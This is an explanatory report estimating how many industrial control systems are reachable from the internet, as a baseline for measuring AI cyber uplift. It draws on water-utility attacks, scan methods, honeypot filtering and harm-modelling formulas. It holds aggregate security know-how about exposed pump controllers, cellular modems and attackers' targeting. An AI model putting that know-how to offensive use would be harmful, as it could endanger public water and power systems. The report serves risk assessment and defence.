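# Internet-exposed industrial control systems as a baseline for estimating AI cyber uplift

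## Exposed industrial control systems and what an uplift baseline is

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers and networks that monitors and runs a physical process, such as pumping water or distributing power. It is a type of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that acts on physical equipment. Early control systems ran on their own closed networks, but many systems can now be reached from the public internet. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), a yearly count by the security firm Bitsight, found about 180,000 internet addresses a month with such equipment behind them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that hackers targeted more than 100 exposed US water systems in July 2026 and disrupted some of them, as Abdullahi reported in *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026).

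AI developers test whether a new model would help people carry out cyberattacks. The results mean little without a baseline, meaning the attacks and harm to expect if the model did not exist. Most of what would go into a baseline is hard to observe, but researchers can at least count exposed industrial control systems.

### A small water utility

A small town might have a well, a treatment plant, a water tower and a few sewage lift stations, which pump wastewater up to where it can flow on by gravity. IBM, describing a small municipality of this kind in New York, explains that the lift stations have to run day and night because sewage overflows if the pumps stop.

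Each site has a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches pumps and valves according to a stored program. The PLC at the tower reads the water level, compares it with a set point, starts the pump when the level falls too low and stops it when the tank is full. American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* compares it to a household thermostat. The operator works through a screen, called a human-machine interface (HMI), that shows levels, pump states and alarms and lets the operator change the set points. A single employee can run the whole town's water system from one screen at the plant.

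Running a cable from the hill to the plant is expensive, so the utility sends the readings through a cellular modem, which connects the PLC to the mobile network. The carrier assigns the modem an internet address. If that address is public and nothing in front of the PLC blocks unknown connections, anyone on the internet can reach the PLC that controls the pump. "Exposed" means only that a device is reachable from the public internet.

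A controller can end up exposed to the internet without anyone being careless. The utility has a small staff, and its sites can be far apart and hard to reach. A remote link lets an employee check a pump after hours or a vendor diagnose a fault without driving out. Censys, which runs one of the large internet scans, found in *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* that most of one manufacturer's exposed controllers were on consumer and mobile carriers' networks. It inferred that these controllers were at sites such as pump stations and substations, where a modem was the only path to the internet.

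A small town seldom programs its own PLCs. It hires a contractor, called a system integrator, to install and configure them, and the integrator wants remote access for maintenance. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* that contractors may have connected most of the exposed US water controllers without the utilities realising it. The claim is tentative, but it fits what CISA told utilities in July, as relayed by Censys (2026), which is that organisations often miss cellular modems when they scan for their own exposed equipment. This is presumably because the modem's address belongs to the carrier, so a utility that checks only its own addresses won't find it.

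Industrial equipment also stays in use longer than office IT. In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency NIST gives office IT a life of three to five years and OT 10 to 15, "and sometimes longer"; Umbelino speaks of hardware that stays in service for 20 to 30. Old controllers often lack encryption or password protection, and may not have the memory to add them. Both the vendor and the owner have to test updates, and the owner then has to plan an outage days or weeks ahead to install them. A connection that somebody set up for convenience can therefore stay in place for years.

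### From exposure to harm

Exposure, vulnerability, compromise and physical harm are four conditions that people easily confuse. Only some of the systems that meet one condition also meet the next. An exposed system is vulnerable if a stranger who reaches it could do something with it that its owner would not allow. It is compromised once somebody has done so. Physical harm occurs only if the intruder's actions damage the water supply or the pumps, or hurt the public.

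Scan counts can overstate the number of real installations exposed to the internet. A scan counts hosts, meaning internet addresses that answer, and a single installation (one physical site or deployment) may show up as several hosts. Other hosts are honeypots, decoys that imitate real devices to observe attackers. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, point out that scanning services recognise honeypots largely by known signatures, so the better decoys pass for real equipment.

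It is less clear how many exposed devices are vulnerable. In office IT many exposed systems are not, since a web server is supposed to face the internet. For a good part of the exposed control equipment, though, being reachable comes close to being vulnerable, because, as Umbelino notes, the most widespread industrial protocol has no security of its own and few sites have adopted the secure variants. Operators' screens can also be unprotected. According to *Internet-Exposed HMIs Pose Cybersecurity Risks to Water and Wastewater Systems* (2024), a fact sheet from the Environmental Protection Agency and CISA, an outsider who reaches such a screen could view maps of the distribution system and event logs, and could change settings that disrupt treatment. Still, some exposed devices have a decent login, and some only report a reading.

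A vulnerable system is compromised only if someone makes the effort to attack it. Attackers have limited time and their own reasons for choosing targets, so a badly protected lift station may keep pumping because nobody attacks it.

The last step depends on engineering more than on computing. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the public warning of 30 July, lists what decided the effect on each victim: whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, which model it was, what function it supported, and whether the staff could switch to manual operation. If the tower's PLC only reports the level, the town loses sight of its tank and sends someone up the hill. If it runs the pump and nobody can take over by hand, pressure falls, and low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the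 pipes. Utilities did report pressure loss and flooding to the FBI. But the narrowing shows even within one episode: of more than 30 water systems that attackers went after in Minnesota, four cities confirmed effects on operations and none reported degraded water quality, by Forescout's account. (Four is the number that confirmed it. Others may have kept quiet.)

A count of exposed systems also leaves out some that attackers can reach. Intruders can enter through a utility's office network or a compromised remote-access service and reach a PLC that no scan would list. The number of future victims could therefore be lower or higher than the count.

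### Two worlds

Uplift is how much an AI model increases an attacker's skill, speed or number of targets over the baseline. Measuring it requires comparing a situation where attackers have the model with one where they don't and everything else is the same. Only one of these situations ever happens, so the other has to be estimated.

Anyone estimating uplift has to choose which world to use as the baseline. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models for the research organisation SaferAI. Their baseline is a world in which attackers have no AI, or AI too weak to help, and they drew most of their data from the few years before attackers widely adopted AI. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model should instead use a world without that model, in which attackers still have every other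 available model. Suppose someone attacks a water utility in 2026 with help from an older chatbot. That help counts as uplift against SaferAI's baseline, but it is already part of the baseline for the developer of a newer model. People who have chosen different baselines can argue for a long time about whether AI "adds" anything.

Either way, there is little data. Murray and colleagues say that attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes, while victims stay silent to protect their reputation and can only report attacks they have detected. This makes the chance of success especially hard to estimate, because doing so requires data on failed attacks too.

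The word "uplift" also covers two quantities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives its most common meaning as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines the uplift from an AI assistant as a difference in risk, measured in expected harm per year. Researchers can measure uplift in ability directly with an uplift study, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), quoting a developer, describes as comparing the performance of a group given the model with that of a group without it. They cannot run such a trial on harm, because it would require attacking real towns. They must always infer harm from ability, and that inference depends partly on the number and condition of the targets.

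Uplift in ability comes in more than one form. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, writing at Google DeepMind, separate three risks:

- More skill. A person who could not have made sense of a lift station's controls now can, and more people become able to attempt a serious attack.
- More volume. Someone who could already disrupt one town gets through many more in the same week.
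- New autonomous behaviour. Software agents carry out parts of an attack with no person directing them, and the attacker's own working hours stop being the limit. A trial that compares people with and without a model is a poor instrument for this, since there may be no person at the keyboard.

Murray and colleagues divide uplift slightly differently. They define "efficacy uplift" as a rise in the chance that an attack succeeds and "volume uplift" as a rise in the number of attacks, but add "target uplift", the ability to attack larger and better defended victims. For control systems, target uplift would mean moving beyond exposed lift stations to plants behind proper gateways.

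Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI is most dangerous where it speeds up a slow stage of an attack or reduces the need for an expert. Finding exposed equipment is already easy, so AI can add little there. Commercial search services list the equipment for a small subscription, and EPA and CISA wrote in 2024 that attackers could "easily" find and exploit weakly protected screens. AI could more plausibly help attackers understand a particular water system well enough to do lasting damage, which is slow, specialised work. Umbelino cites an observation by the industrial security firm Dragos that intruders have begun to collect configuration files and alarm data to learn how their targets' physical processes work.

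### Four factors

A simple account of the harm runs as follows:

$$\text{expected harm per period} = \text{reachable installations} \times \text{share attacked} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm per success}$$

Each factor is conditional on the one before it. The probability of success applies only to installations that someone attacks, and the harm is an average over the attacks that succeed. Attackers do not choose targets at random, so neither figure necessarily holds for exposed systems in general. Harm also needs a unit, and Murray and colleagues use dollars per year, which suits ransomware losses better than the effects of a boil-water notice.

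The formula is similar to the standard one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, computes risk as the frequency of attacks times the probability of success times the harm. SaferAI then splits the frequency by attacker, into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes, while the formula above splits it by target. The two agree if every attempt falls on a different installation, but only the version by target has an upper limit, because the share of installations attacked cannot exceed 100%. Attackers who already try every exposed lift station would therefore gain little from making more attempts, while those who try only a few could gain much more.

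A scan measures only the first factor, the number of reachable installations, and only once the count of hosts has been converted into a count of installations and honeypots have been removed. It contains no information about the share attacked, the chance of success or the harm per success, which are the factors a model could change most directly. More attacks, or more people able to attack, would raise the share attacked. More skill would raise the chance of success and perhaps the harm per success, and autonomous agents could raise all three. The number of reachable installations depends mainly on what utilities and contractors connect and disconnect, although target uplift would in effect increase it.

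Whether the count matters at all depends on how one states the uplift. Write $N$ for reachable installations, $a$ for the share attacked, $p$ for the chance of success and $h$ for the harm per success, with subscript 0 for the baseline and 1 for the world with the model. If $N$ is the same in both worlds, the extra harm is

$$N\,(a_1 p_1 h_1 - a_0 p_0 h_0),$$

which grows in proportion to the count. The ratio of the two harms, $a_1 p_1 h_1 / a_0 p_0 h_0$, does not contain $N$. Someone who asks how many times worse a model makes things can ignore the scans; someone who asks how much worse cannot. Murray and colleagues state most of their results as ratios.

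The formula's weakest point is that it treats each town as a separate case. Umbelino warns that a mistake at one site is likely to recur at every other site the same integrator set up, and the FBI and EPA noticed similar third-party network setups across several of the July victims. The product can still give the right average, but a dozen towns may be hit in one week after a long quiet period. Towns that all need the same contractor at once will probably also recover more slowly than a single town would.

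One question is how the baseline should affect capability thresholds, the levels of measured or judged ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that such thresholds measure a source of risk rather than the risk itself. The number of exposed systems could be a reason to raise or lower a threshold. If the lift stations are already open to anyone, a capable model gives attackers little they lacked, and a developer might tolerate more capability. But if thousands of stations are exposed and few have ever been attacked, even a small increase in the number of attacks could do real damage, and the developer should tolerate less.

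The other question is whether AI speeds up remediation as much as it extends attackers' reach. Reach is the number of systems an attacker can find and act on in a given time. Remediation means taking an exposed system off the public internet, or securing it, once someone has found it. Finding the lift station is the easy part for both sides, and scanning faster doesn't shorten the steps the defender has to take next. The defender has to learn who owns it, and Umbelino reports that the address often leads only to an internet provider. The utility may then have to schedule an outage and ask its integrator to make the change.

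## Internet scans: how many control systems can be reached

Counts of reachable control systems come from companies that scan the whole internet and from academics who use those companies' data. Recent worldwide totals range from about 68,000 to about 180,000, except for one that reaches 20 million. Each group has its own methods for recognising control systems and its own rules for what counts as one, and the totals are hard to interpret without knowing both.

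### How a scan recognises a control system

There are about four billion internet addresses of the most common kind, few enough for a scanner to try them all. In *Censys*, Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe how their company's scanner sends a short probe to each address and notes which ones answer. An answer alone doesn't identify the device, so the scanner then tries to exchange messages in a particular protocol, the fixed format two devices use to communicate. A web server and a pump controller use different protocols, so a device that correctly completes the opening exchange in an industrial protocol is probably industrial equipment, or a good decoy. According to Durumeric and colleagues, the scanner never tries to get past a login or exploit a flaw. It repeats the exchange at least once a day and drops a service that hasn't responded for 72 hours.

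A simpler method is to look for telltale words in the text a device sends back, but this can greatly overcount control systems. In August 2024 Durumeric and colleagues took the control systems that several search engines listed and contacted them again to see which were real. For one widely used type of controller software, Shodan, the oldest of these search engines, listed 216,000 services. Only about 2,600 were genuine, because Shodan had matched two everyday English words that hundreds of thousands of ordinary web servers also send. Censys listed 2,700, of which 2,500 were genuine. Censys staff made the comparison using their own checking software, so its finer rankings deserve some suspicion, but Shodan's eightyfold error is too large to depend on close judgements.

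*Online Discoverability and Vulnerabilities of ICS/SCADA Devices in the Netherlands* (Ceron, Chromik and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem earlier, on a national scale. It used Shodan's data for late May and June 2018, which covered 3.09 million reachable systems in the country. Of these, 68,166 accepted a connection of the sort that industrial protocols use. The researchers compared each reply with two lists of signatures, one that identifies a control system with certainty and one that rules it out. This confirmed 989 control systems. Most of the other candidates were ordinary computers and consumer devices, but some matched neither list and stayed unclassified, so 989 is a minimum. Counting every candidate as a control system would have given a total nearly seventy times the confirmed number.

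### Services, hosts and monthly addresses

A single lift station can be recorded as one, two or three systems, depending on what a study counts. If its controller supports two industrial protocols and connects to the internet through a cellular modem, a study that counts services records two, one for each protocol. A study that counts hosts records one, because both protocols are reachable at the same address. If the mobile carrier gives the modem a new address twice in March, a count of unique addresses for the month records three.

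Censys has published counts of services and hosts, while Bitsight counts unique addresses per month. Umbelino says the monthly count is easy to explain and to compare over time, and prefers it to the yearly total in Bitsight's previous report. Control equipment changes address so often that a yearly total could greatly overstate how many devices are exposed at any one moment. A monthly count can also overstate that number, but by less.

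### The totals and their trend

Censys's *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) gives about 129,000 exposed hosts in 2024 and an average of 134,000 in early 2026, a rise of about 4%. Hosts are the only unit with figures for both years. Censys's 2024 report also counted over 145,000 services, according to Hannenberg's *Global ICS Exposures* (2025), and news coverage, including SecurityWeek's *ICS Security*, often called these "systems". Comparing that figure with the 134,000 hosts would wrongly suggest that exposure fell by 11,000, because the two figures count different things.

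The 4% rise is a corrected figure. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that a summer preview of the Censys report put the 2026 total at 138,000, which would have been a rise of 7%. On 27 August, Censys (2026) removed about 4,000 hosts that it had decided, on review, were probably not real control systems. Asia's share of the total dropped from 27% to 25%, so most of the removed hosts were probably there. The full report, which Censys (2026) released on 14 October, kept the lower total. Misclassified hosts had accounted for almost half of the apparent growth, and a change of a few per cent in any of these series could have a similar cause.

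Bitsight had expected the total to pass 200,000 addresses a month if the rise in its 2024 scans continued. Umbelino found instead that the count for the 13 protocols Bitsight had followed through 2024 peaked in January 2025 and stayed near 170,000 for the rest of the year. The reported total was higher, at about 180,000, only because Bitsight added two protocols, one for backup power supplies and one for remote control of electricity grids.

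Rodda and Mavroudis, working at an Australian defence research agency and the Alan Turing Institute, found far fewer devices. They searched Shodan for 15 common protocols and got 68,243 results worldwide. (The similarity to the number of Dutch candidates is a coincidence.) Their use of Shodan explains a good deal of the difference. When Durumeric and colleagues checked the search engines' listings protocol by protocol, the services they could confirm add up to roughly 62,000 for Shodan and 141,000 for Censys. Shodan's unconfirmed total was higher. SecurityWeek got about 110,000 from a quick search when Censys published its figure of 145,000.

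A much looser definition gives a figure more than a hundred times as large. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), written with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory, puts the number of "OT-related devices" on the public internet at nearly 20 million. These devices can't be the same population as the controllers and operator screens in the other counts, so a baseline for attacks on pumps and substations should not start from this figure.

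### Where the systems are

Censys counted over 40,000 exposed hosts in the United States, 32% of its total. Turkey was second with fewer than 10,000. North America as a whole had about 38%, much the same as in earlier years.

Europe's share of exposed hosts fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026, while Censys reports that Asia's rose from 22% to 25%. Applying Europe's shares to the total host counts shows that its number of hosts also fell, from about 47,000 to 43,000. France, Italy and Belgium account for about 85% of that decline. Censys mentions NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, as a possible contributor but says its data cannot establish the cause. NIS2 covers the whole Union, so it would not by itself explain why the decline was concentrated in three countries.

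Belgium's part in it has some independent support. Umbelino found that between the first and second halves of 2025, Belgian exposure fell by 42% on the most widespread industrial protocol and by 50% on one common in smart buildings, but rose by 80% on another building protocol. Umbelino reads the falls as consistent with a deliberate clean-up, alongside real growth in building automation. Changes in a single country and protocol are weak evidence for much more than that, since improved probes or new decoys can also produce them.

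About 70% of the exposed hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, a share that Censys found steady for two and a half years. Business networks have around 25% and cloud platforms around 5%, according to Cybersecurity Dive's reading of a chart. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Verizon's cellular network alone has 10% of all exposed hosts and 27.5% of exposed operator screens. That 10% is about 13,400 hosts, more than in Turkey and nearly a third of the US total.

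Cellular modems account for much of this, as they did for the small water utility. The pattern predates the recent surge of interest. Ceron and colleagues sorted their 989 Dutch devices by network and found that the ten networks with the most devices all belonged to internet providers. They could not tell which organisations ran the equipment.

### What kind of equipment it is

A large part of what the scans find runs heating, lighting and lifts, rather than water plants or power stations. Censys' *Research Report* attributed over half of an earlier count of more than 40,000 exposed devices in the United States to building-control protocols. The remaining 18,000 were more likely to run an industrial process. In the Dutch sample, 55% of the confirmed devices came from a single manufacturer whose products mostly connect building systems. Two protocols make up around half of everything Umbelino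 counted, and one of them is a framework for managing large commercial buildings.

The mix of protocols differs by region. SecurityWeek lists protocols for buildings, fuel tanks and operator panels as more common in North America, and those for general automation and electricity grids as more common in Europe. Two regions with equal counts can therefore offer an attacker different targets. This matters more for a baseline of harm than the 4% growth, because stopping a town's pumps would do far more harm than turning off an office building's heating.

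Operator screens are easier to trace to a site or industry than controllers, because they often show a site's name or a diagram of the process. According to SecurityWeek's report on Censys's 2024 findings, 34% of the exposed screens of one North American make belonged to water systems and 23% to agriculture. For controllers, Rodda and Mavroudis found that only about a fifth of devices on the most common protocol returned any information about their make or model. Solar charge controllers were common among those that did, so some of the "industrial" total is quite small equipment.

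The devices that do identify themselves often run old software. About 1,200 controllers of one popular model still had a flaw that could let an outsider run code on them, more than seven years after it was disclosed in January 2018. About half of the Siemens controllers in the study lacked available security updates. In the Netherlands, Ceron and colleagues had found known vulnerabilities in only 63 of 989 devices, or 6%. But that count covers only published software flaws that the researchers could match to a reported version. They considered all 989 devices vulnerable because strangers could reach them.

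The number of addresses has levelled off, but the equipment behind them has gained functions. Manufacturers now build web pages, file transfer and remote login into controllers that once used only an industrial protocol, and some units send their data straight to a cloud service. Each of these services can have its own flaws and misconfigurations. Umbelino tracked ordinary services separately and found that exposure through them rose slowly during 2025. More than 80% of the hosts in Censys's latest count also run an ordinary IT service, and Pogorelec points out that an attacker may then not need to understand the industrial protocol. The Dutch devices of 2018 averaged 1.2 services each. The Censys and Dutch samples are defined too differently for an exact comparison, but the apparent increase agrees with Bitsight's findings.

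In the harm formula, the number of reachable installations can stay level while the chance of success rises. More people can also attempt an attack, because far more people know how to use a web page than an industrial protocol. Web access therefore lowers the skill an attacker needs even without AI, so it belongs in the baseline.

The search engines themselves already use machine learning. Rodda and Mavroudis describe how Shodan takes screenshots of exposed graphical interfaces, uses an image classifier to label the ones that look industrial, and makes the text on them searchable. Previously, someone had to look at each picture to tell an operator's screen from an office desktop, or accept many false matches. This help is also part of the baseline for measuring uplift from any newer model.

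### Weighting the count by industry

A large country will have more exposed equipment than a small one even if its engineers are more careful. The ideal correction would divide the number of exposed devices by the total number of devices in the country, but nobody knows that total. Bitsight's previous report divided by population instead. This time Umbelino divided by industrial energy consumption, reasoning that most control equipment is in industry and that energy use roughly indicates how much industry a country has.

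Dividing exposures by industrial consumption changes the ranking of countries. Britain has about 2,600 exposures and Portugal about 1,100, but Bitsight puts Britain's industrial consumption at 814 terawatt-hours and Portugal's at 86. Portugal therefore has 12.8 exposures per terawatt-hour, four times Britain's 3.2. Lithuania, unremarkable in the raw count, has by far the highest rate, followed by Greece and Denmark. The United States, China, Russia and Japan fall towards the bottom.

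Lithuania's exposure on the grid-control protocol also rose by 107% during 2025. Umbelino wanted this change investigated more than any other, given the country's position and the interest that Russian and Iranian groups had shown in grid equipment. He did not treat it as a settled finding.

Umbelino rightly calls the energy measure coarse. An aluminium smelter uses an enormous amount of electricity at one site, so a country with heavy industry looks less exposed than it is. A country with many small factories can have many controllers but use little energy, which makes its ratio too high. Umbelino writes that the measure undercounts exposure in such countries, but dividing by a small number raises the ratio. If one of the two most exposed protocols is used to control office blocks, industrial energy is also the wrong divisor for much of the count.

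Even if measured perfectly, the number of exposed systems per terawatt-hour would mainly indicate how carefully a country connects its equipment, which is useful to a national regulator. A baseline needs the number of installations an attacker can reach, and the raw count is a better guide to that. The United States may have a fairly low ratio and still offer more targets than any other country.

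### The studies side by side

| Study | Unit | Period | Scope | Total | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannenberg, on Censys's 2024 report | Services | 2024 | World | About 145,000 | None given |
| Censys, 2026 report | Hosts (average) | Early 2026 | World | About 134,000 | Up about 4% from 129,000 in 2024 |
| Umbelino, older set | Unique addresses per month | 2025 | World, 13 protocols | About 170,000 | Peak in January, then flat |
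| Umbelino, wider set | Unique addresses per month | 2025 | World, 15 protocols | About 180,000 | Roughly flat |
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Devices listed by Shodan | Published 2025 | World, 15 protocols | 68,243 | Single count |
| Ceron and colleagues | Devices confirmed by signature | May–June 2018 | Netherlands, 39 protocols | 989 | Single count |

The groups count exposed systems very differently, but their worldwide totals are all roughly a hundred thousand and differ by a factor of only about two and a half. They also agree reasonably well on geography. Rodda and Mavroudis found the heaviest concentrations in the United States, Canada, Turkey, Spain, Italy and Germany, and Censys, using its own scanner, ranks the United States first and Turkey second.

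The agreement on the trend is more useful for a baseline than the agreement on size. Censys and Bitsight use different scanners and different units, and neither found much change. Geller (2026) notes in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* that years of published flaws and attacks have not reduced exposure by much either. Over the same period, AI models became far more capable. If attacks on control systems have multiplied since 2024, a 4% rise in hosts cannot be the reason. Either attackers are trying a larger share of the systems they could already reach, they are succeeding more often, or victims have become more willing to report attacks. AI could have contributed to either of the first two, but so could a war, a change in what attackers want, or the addition of web pages to controllers that had none.

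## Checks on the scans: why the counts differ and what they leave out

In late July 2026, as attackers hit water utilities in several US states, three security companies counted the same small population of exposed controllers within days of one another. The controllers were made by Rockwell Automation, the manufacturer that the FBI and EPA named in their warning. Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) reported 2,945 US hosts, while Flare, a threat intelligence company, found 1,610. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, compared Flare's data with Censys's published results to explain the gap, and we can use that comparison to roughly estimate the size of most of the errors in a scan.

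### Two searches for one manufacturer

Both companies relied on what a device sends back when a scanner contacts it. Censys splits the reply into fields and counts a host if the manufacturer field contains Rockwell's name. Flare did no scanning itself, but searched Shodan for hosts that Shodan had labelled with a Rockwell product name. If a controller correctly reports its manufacturer but Shodan fails to label its model, the controller appears only in Censys's count. Both totals can be right because the companies counted slightly different sets of hosts.

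Cheek could not tell whether Shodan had missed the other devices or had found them and left them unlabelled. On 3 August, Forescout searched Shodan for the manufacturer's name instead of a product name and found 2,844 US devices, only 3% fewer than Censys. Shodan evidently had most of the records, so the wording of the search probably explains more of the gap than the choice of search engine.

People who repeat these figures can introduce new errors. WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026), a notice to water utilities about Flare's analysis, put the number of US devices between 1,512 and about 4,148, but the higher figure was Censys's worldwide total.

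### From hosts to installations

The largest correction is for hosts that belong to the same installation. Cheek took 434 US hosts from Censys's search results and merged those with neighbouring addresses on the same network. That left 285 groups, or 1.52 hosts per group. Nearly half the hosts had at least one neighbour, and the longest run had 19 hosts with identical software. Dividing 2,945 hosts by 1.52 gives about 1,900 installations. A looser merging rule gives about 1,600.

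Neighbouring addresses suggest a common owner because a utility or its integrator typically activates a batch of SIM cards together, and the mobile carrier assigns the modems consecutive addresses, which they keep. Forescout found a likely example in one of the cities that attackers targeted, where 15 hosts had adjacent addresses, similar serial numbers, largely the same firmware and identical map coordinates. The hosts could plausibly belong to the city's water utility, but Forescout could not confirm the owner.

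The rule merges unrelated customers if, say, an integrator sets up several small utilities in the same week. It also splits a single site whose devices have scattered addresses or use two carriers. Cheek saw more wrong splits than wrong merges, which would make 1.52 too low.

A more basic problem is that a batch of SIM cards identifies a purchase, and one purchase can cover many sites. In Plymouth, Minnesota, the July attack affected two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, all on cellular connections. If the city had bought those connections in one order, Cheek's rule could count all 16 sites as one installation. That would be the right way to count utilities at risk, but the original host count might be closer to the number of pumps an attacker could stop.

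The ratio may also be too high because of how Cheek chose the sample. Cheek copied the 434 hosts from pages of search results, where neighbours tend to appear together, so long runs may be over-represented. Samples of 330 and 334 hosts gave nearly the same figure, but they were collected the same way and would share any bias. In the notes on method, Cheek therefore claims only that the ratio is at least 1.4, which would allow up to 2,100 installations. A random sample of the same size would not have been better, because picking one host in seven would separate most neighbours and make the ratio too low. The obvious remedy is to group all 2,945 hosts.

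Flare also sells exposure monitoring and advertises it partway through the article, beside a warning that published counts can differ from real ones. It competes with Censys and gains if readers trust free totals less. Cheek is open about the method's weaknesses, and nothing in the figures looks slanted. But the 1.52 figure depends on one company's interpretation of a competitor's search results, so 1,900 is better treated as the middle of a range than as a measurement.

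### Modems, honeypots and mistaken identity

Many of the hosts that answer as Rockwell controllers are cellular modems that pass traffic through to a controller behind them. Of the 4,131 hosts worldwide that answered this way, 1,503 (36%) ran management software from one of two modem makers. Cheek writes that the exposed host is "usually" a modem. The 36% figure doesn't establish this, but the count would miss modems that don't show their management page. Censys also found 59% of the hosts on three mobile carriers, so the claim is plausible.

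This error affects what the count measures more than how large it is. Each of these modems normally has a controller behind it, since something returned a Rockwell reply. But the count measures ways into a site, so a site with one controller and four modems looks the same as a site with five controllers. A few of the hosts were other devices, including a security camera and a router running building software. The distinction between modem and controller matters most to whoever secures the site, because hardening the controller leaves the modem's login page exposed.

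Honeypots inflate the count. Flare found 42 apparent US controllers with the same serial number, all on rented cloud servers. A real serial number belongs to one device, and pump controllers do not usually run in data centres. Cheek excluded every host on a cloud network and every serial number that appeared on eight or more unrelated hosts. This cut Flare's count by 6%, from 1,610 to 1,512, but reduced the apparent number of one family of larger controllers by more than a third. According to Cheek, Censys labels some honeypots in its data but still includes them in its published totals.

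Peer-reviewed research finds a larger share. Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025), in *All that Glitters is not Gold*, used Censys's raw data on 17 industrial protocols and looked for three kinds of clue:

- known signatures of honeypot software, such as a factory-set serial number that no real device would have;
- an address at a hosting company or, as a weaker clue, at a university;
- an implausible number of open services, since a real controller seldom runs more than a handful.

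Suspected honeypots made up 15% of hosts in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. Leaving out low-confidence cases reduces the shares to about 10% and 21%. Earlier studies had reported lower shares, between 0.1% and 8%, mostly because they looked for fewer kinds of honeypot.

Almost the entire increase in suspected honeypots came from one protocol, used for debugging embedded devices, where they rose from about 6,300 to 26,200. The worldwide total of exposed control systems rose by 12% between the two dates, from about 140,000 to 157,000, but only because it included suspected honeypots; the number of hosts that looked real fell by 2%.

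The reliability of these shares depends on how many honeypots go unrecognised. Mladenov and colleagues set up two of their own, and their method caught both. They also tested the second and third clues on honeypots already known from signatures. The clues would have caught 99.8% of those imitating fuel-tank gauges and 91% of those imitating Siemens controllers. That is a good result, but honeypots with known signatures are the easy cases. A honeypot on an ordinary company network with a single open service would pass as real. A genuine system that runs through a hosting company could also be mistaken for a honeypot.

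The share of hosts that are honeypots varies by country and protocol. Of 9,709 hosts in Turkey, 32 were identified as honeypots with medium or high confidence, while for one rare protocol the worldwide share was 92%. For the protocol that Rockwell's controllers use, suspected honeypots made up about 8% of hosts worldwide in April 2024 and 13% the following January. Flare's 6%, which covers one manufacturer in one country, is reasonably consistent with those two figures. Removing 6% to 13% from Censys's count of 2,945 and dividing by 1.52 leaves roughly 1,700 to 1,800 installations, assuming that honeypots are as common in Censys's US list as in these samples and that they cluster as other hosts do.

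In August 2026, Censys corrected its worldwide count from about 138,000 hosts to 134,000, a cut of about 3%. It said only that the removed hosts were probably not real control systems, so they could have been honeypots or ordinary computers. Censys did not mention a similar check of the 2024 hosts. If some of those were also false, the real rise since 2024 was larger than 4%.

Many early surveys counted every address where a port customarily used by industrial systems was open. A port is a number that works like a telephone extension, and any program can use it, so this method overcounts far more than one that requires a real protocol exchange. When Mladenov and colleagues tried it, they got about 23 extra hosts for every one that a protocol exchange had found, which would put the worldwide total above three million. One earlier study that they review started with 270,283 hosts chosen by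 port and could identify only 106,382 of them as possible control systems by how they communicated. A very high total is therefore more likely to come from a weak test than from a better search.

### Devices that come and go

Flare's search returned 1,512 results at one moment and 2,810 when it was run for a month. Cheek concluded that the counts differ because devices drop off the internet and come back as their links fail and recover. The usual explanation would be that carriers keep giving the same modems new addresses, so that one device is counted several times. Cheek tested this by tracking serial numbers and models, and found that only 28 of 2,623 distinct devices appeared at more than one address.

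Mladenov and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from worldwide data. Between January and April 2024, 33,869 apparently real hosts disappeared and 45,106 new ones appeared, but the number on each network hardly changed. They inferred that most were the same devices at new addresses. The two findings may be compatible, because the worldwide data covered every kind of internet connection over more than three months, while Cheek's covered one manufacturer's US devices, mainly on mobile networks, for one month. Only Cheek tracked individual devices by serial number, which is the better test where serial numbers are available.

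The near-doubling still calls for caution. Cheek reports that the population changes by about 1% from day to day. If that meant 1% of the devices were new each day, a month would add only about 450 to the original 1,512. The figure must therefore describe the net change in the total, with far more devices appearing and disappearing each day. Forescout's result is another reason for caution, because a single Shodan search on one day found 2,844 devices, slightly more than Flare found in a whole month. Shodan keeps some listings after a device stops responding. When Durumeric and colleagues tested a random selection of its listings for all types of service in 2024, only about 68% were still accurate. One search can therefore include many devices that were online recently but no longer are. Cheek gives the finding moderate confidence and says it needs a longer period of observation.

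The right figure for a baseline depends on how long the attacker keeps looking. Someone who tries every exposed controller in one night can reach only those online that night, while someone who returns every day for a month can reach nearly all of them, including the lift station whose modem works four days a week. Censys's figure of 2,945 falls between the two, because Censys keeps counting a device for 72 hours after its last reply. For a utility, one clean check does not prove that a controller is off the internet.

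### Missing equipment and misleading maps

Some older Rockwell controllers use a protocol that predates the one used for all these counts. Flare searched for it separately and found 41 US hosts, 34 of which were missing from its main data. Adding those 34 would raise the count of 1,512 by about 2%. The omission may matter more in the water sector, where some lift stations may still run on such controllers.

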